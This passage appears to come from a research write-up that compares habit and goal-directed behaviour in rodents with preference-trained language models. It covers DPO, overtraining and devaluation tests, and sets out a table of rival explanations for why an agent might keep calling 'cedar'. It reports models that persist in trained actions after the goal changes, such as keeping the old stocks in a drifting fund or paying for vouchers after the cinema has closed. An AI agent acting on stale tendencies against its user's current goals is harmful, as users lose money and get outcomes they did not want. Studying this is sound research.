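An experimenter can undo all of DPO's preference training by going back to the reference policy, while nobody can return a trained rat to its exact state before training. But going back removes everything DPO taught, including any goals, so it can isolate the effects of preference training but can't show whether they are habitual or goal-directed.

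### Practice and hunger

In *Adolescent obesity induces sex-specific alterations of action control*, experimenters tested the same mice for sensitivity to devaluation after 3, 9 and 17 days on one training schedule. Between the tests, the mice kept pressing, getting food and returning to their cages. A developer can train a model on 10,000 preference pairs once or on 1,000 pairs ten times. Both give 10,000 training examples, but the second may lead the model to memorize particular pairs. Unlike the mice, which did the pressing themselves, the model doesn't have to write any of the answers in either case.

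If habits grow because an animal repeats an action, reinforcement learning on a model's own answers is a closer match than ordinary DPO, in which the model doesn't produce answers during training. Repeated passes over a pair also have less and less effect in DPO, because the weight on the pair falls from 0.5 to 0.018 as the gap in implicit reward between the preferred and rejected answers grows from 0 to 4.

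Gibson and colleagues found that what their networks learned depended on the number of different rules as well as the length of training. With few rules, the networks learned to recognize the ones they had memorized. With many, they learned to estimate the probabilities from the sequence and kept doing so. With an intermediate number, they first learned to estimate the probabilities but relied on memorized rules after further training. An experiment on overtraining in language models should therefore vary the number of examples and the number of passes separately.

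Hunger has no obvious counterpart in a language model. In *Domain-specific and sex-dependent behavioral alterations in the BTBR mouse model of autism*, experimenters let mice eat as much as they wanted of either their training pellets or ordinary grain before a test. Both foods made the mice full, but the mice had learned to press only for the pellets. Eating changed how much they wanted the pellets without any message about the pellets' value. An experimenter working with a model can only give it information or change its network.

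A policy's lack of hunger weakens the comparison only somewhat, because a devaluation test doesn't require hunger. People, for example, respond to messages that a kind of coin has lost its value. Using information also avoids some problems with food. *Habitual Behavior Is Mediated by a Shift in Response-Outcome Encoding* acknowledges that in its own test, mice that had just drunk their fill of sugar water may have pressed the lever less because they were full, regardless of what they knew about it.

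Checking whether devaluation has worked is harder, though. A rat can refuse the devalued food, but a model can only choose between the two vouchers. Zhou and Ackerman's results show that such choices can be consistent and still have no detectable effect on how well a model does a task. A model that chooses the museum voucher ranks it higher, but the voucher's value may not influence the model's other behavior.

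### Rival explanations

A model may stop calling cedar without planning, or keep calling it without having a habit. The table lists the main explanations for each result.

| What the model does after the news | Possible explanation | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Stops calling cedar | It works out step by step where the call leads | Change the route as well as the outcome, and look for plans in its activations |
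| Stops | It uses a stored prediction of where the call leads, as a successor representation does | See whether it also stops when only the route changes |
| Stops | Words such as "closed" trigger refusals | Announce that something irrelevant has closed |
| Stops | It continues familiar text about such experiments | Use forecasts for news in the prompt and a told copy for trained behavior |
| Stops | It plays a character learned from text | Have an untrained copy play that character without the news |
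| Stops | The reference policy already had this sensitivity | Give the reference policy the same test |
| Stops | Bad news makes it less active in general | See whether it still calls maple |
| Continues calling cedar | The trained tendency doesn't depend on the outcome | Rule out the other explanations, then see whether persistence grows with practice |
| Continues | It missed the news or didn't believe it | Ask about the cinema in a separate conversation |
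| Continues | It doesn't know where cedar leads or can't combine the facts | Test each fact, then put them all in the prompt |
| Continues | It infers that the news doesn't apply to this situation | Make clear that the news applies here |
| Continues | It copies its earlier actions | Start a new conversation for every request |
| Continues | It thinks its instructions require the call | Reword the instructions |
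| Continues | It favors one answer position or format | Swap the positions and change the format |
| Continues | Training damaged its general abilities | Test it on unrelated tasks |

Unclear instructions can explain some failures that look like persistence, but not all of them. In experiments by Menon and colleagues, GPT-5 mini took over a drifting investment fund and struggled to follow its goal perfectly under the original instructions. It followed the goal consistently once the instructions made clear that its budget included the stocks the fund already held. In another test, several models put new money into the right stocks but kept the old ones, even though the instructions were clear and most of the models had identified the new goal.

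The devaluation test still measures whether a model's behavior follows the current value of an outcome, whatever produces that behavior. If an agent keeps paying for cinema vouchers after the cinema closes, the user loses money whether the cause is a habit, a missed message or a failure to combine two facts. But the cause affects how to fix the problem and what the agent is likely to do in other situations. A clearer prompt may be enough for an agent that misunderstood its instructions, while an agent with a strong trained tendency may need retraining.
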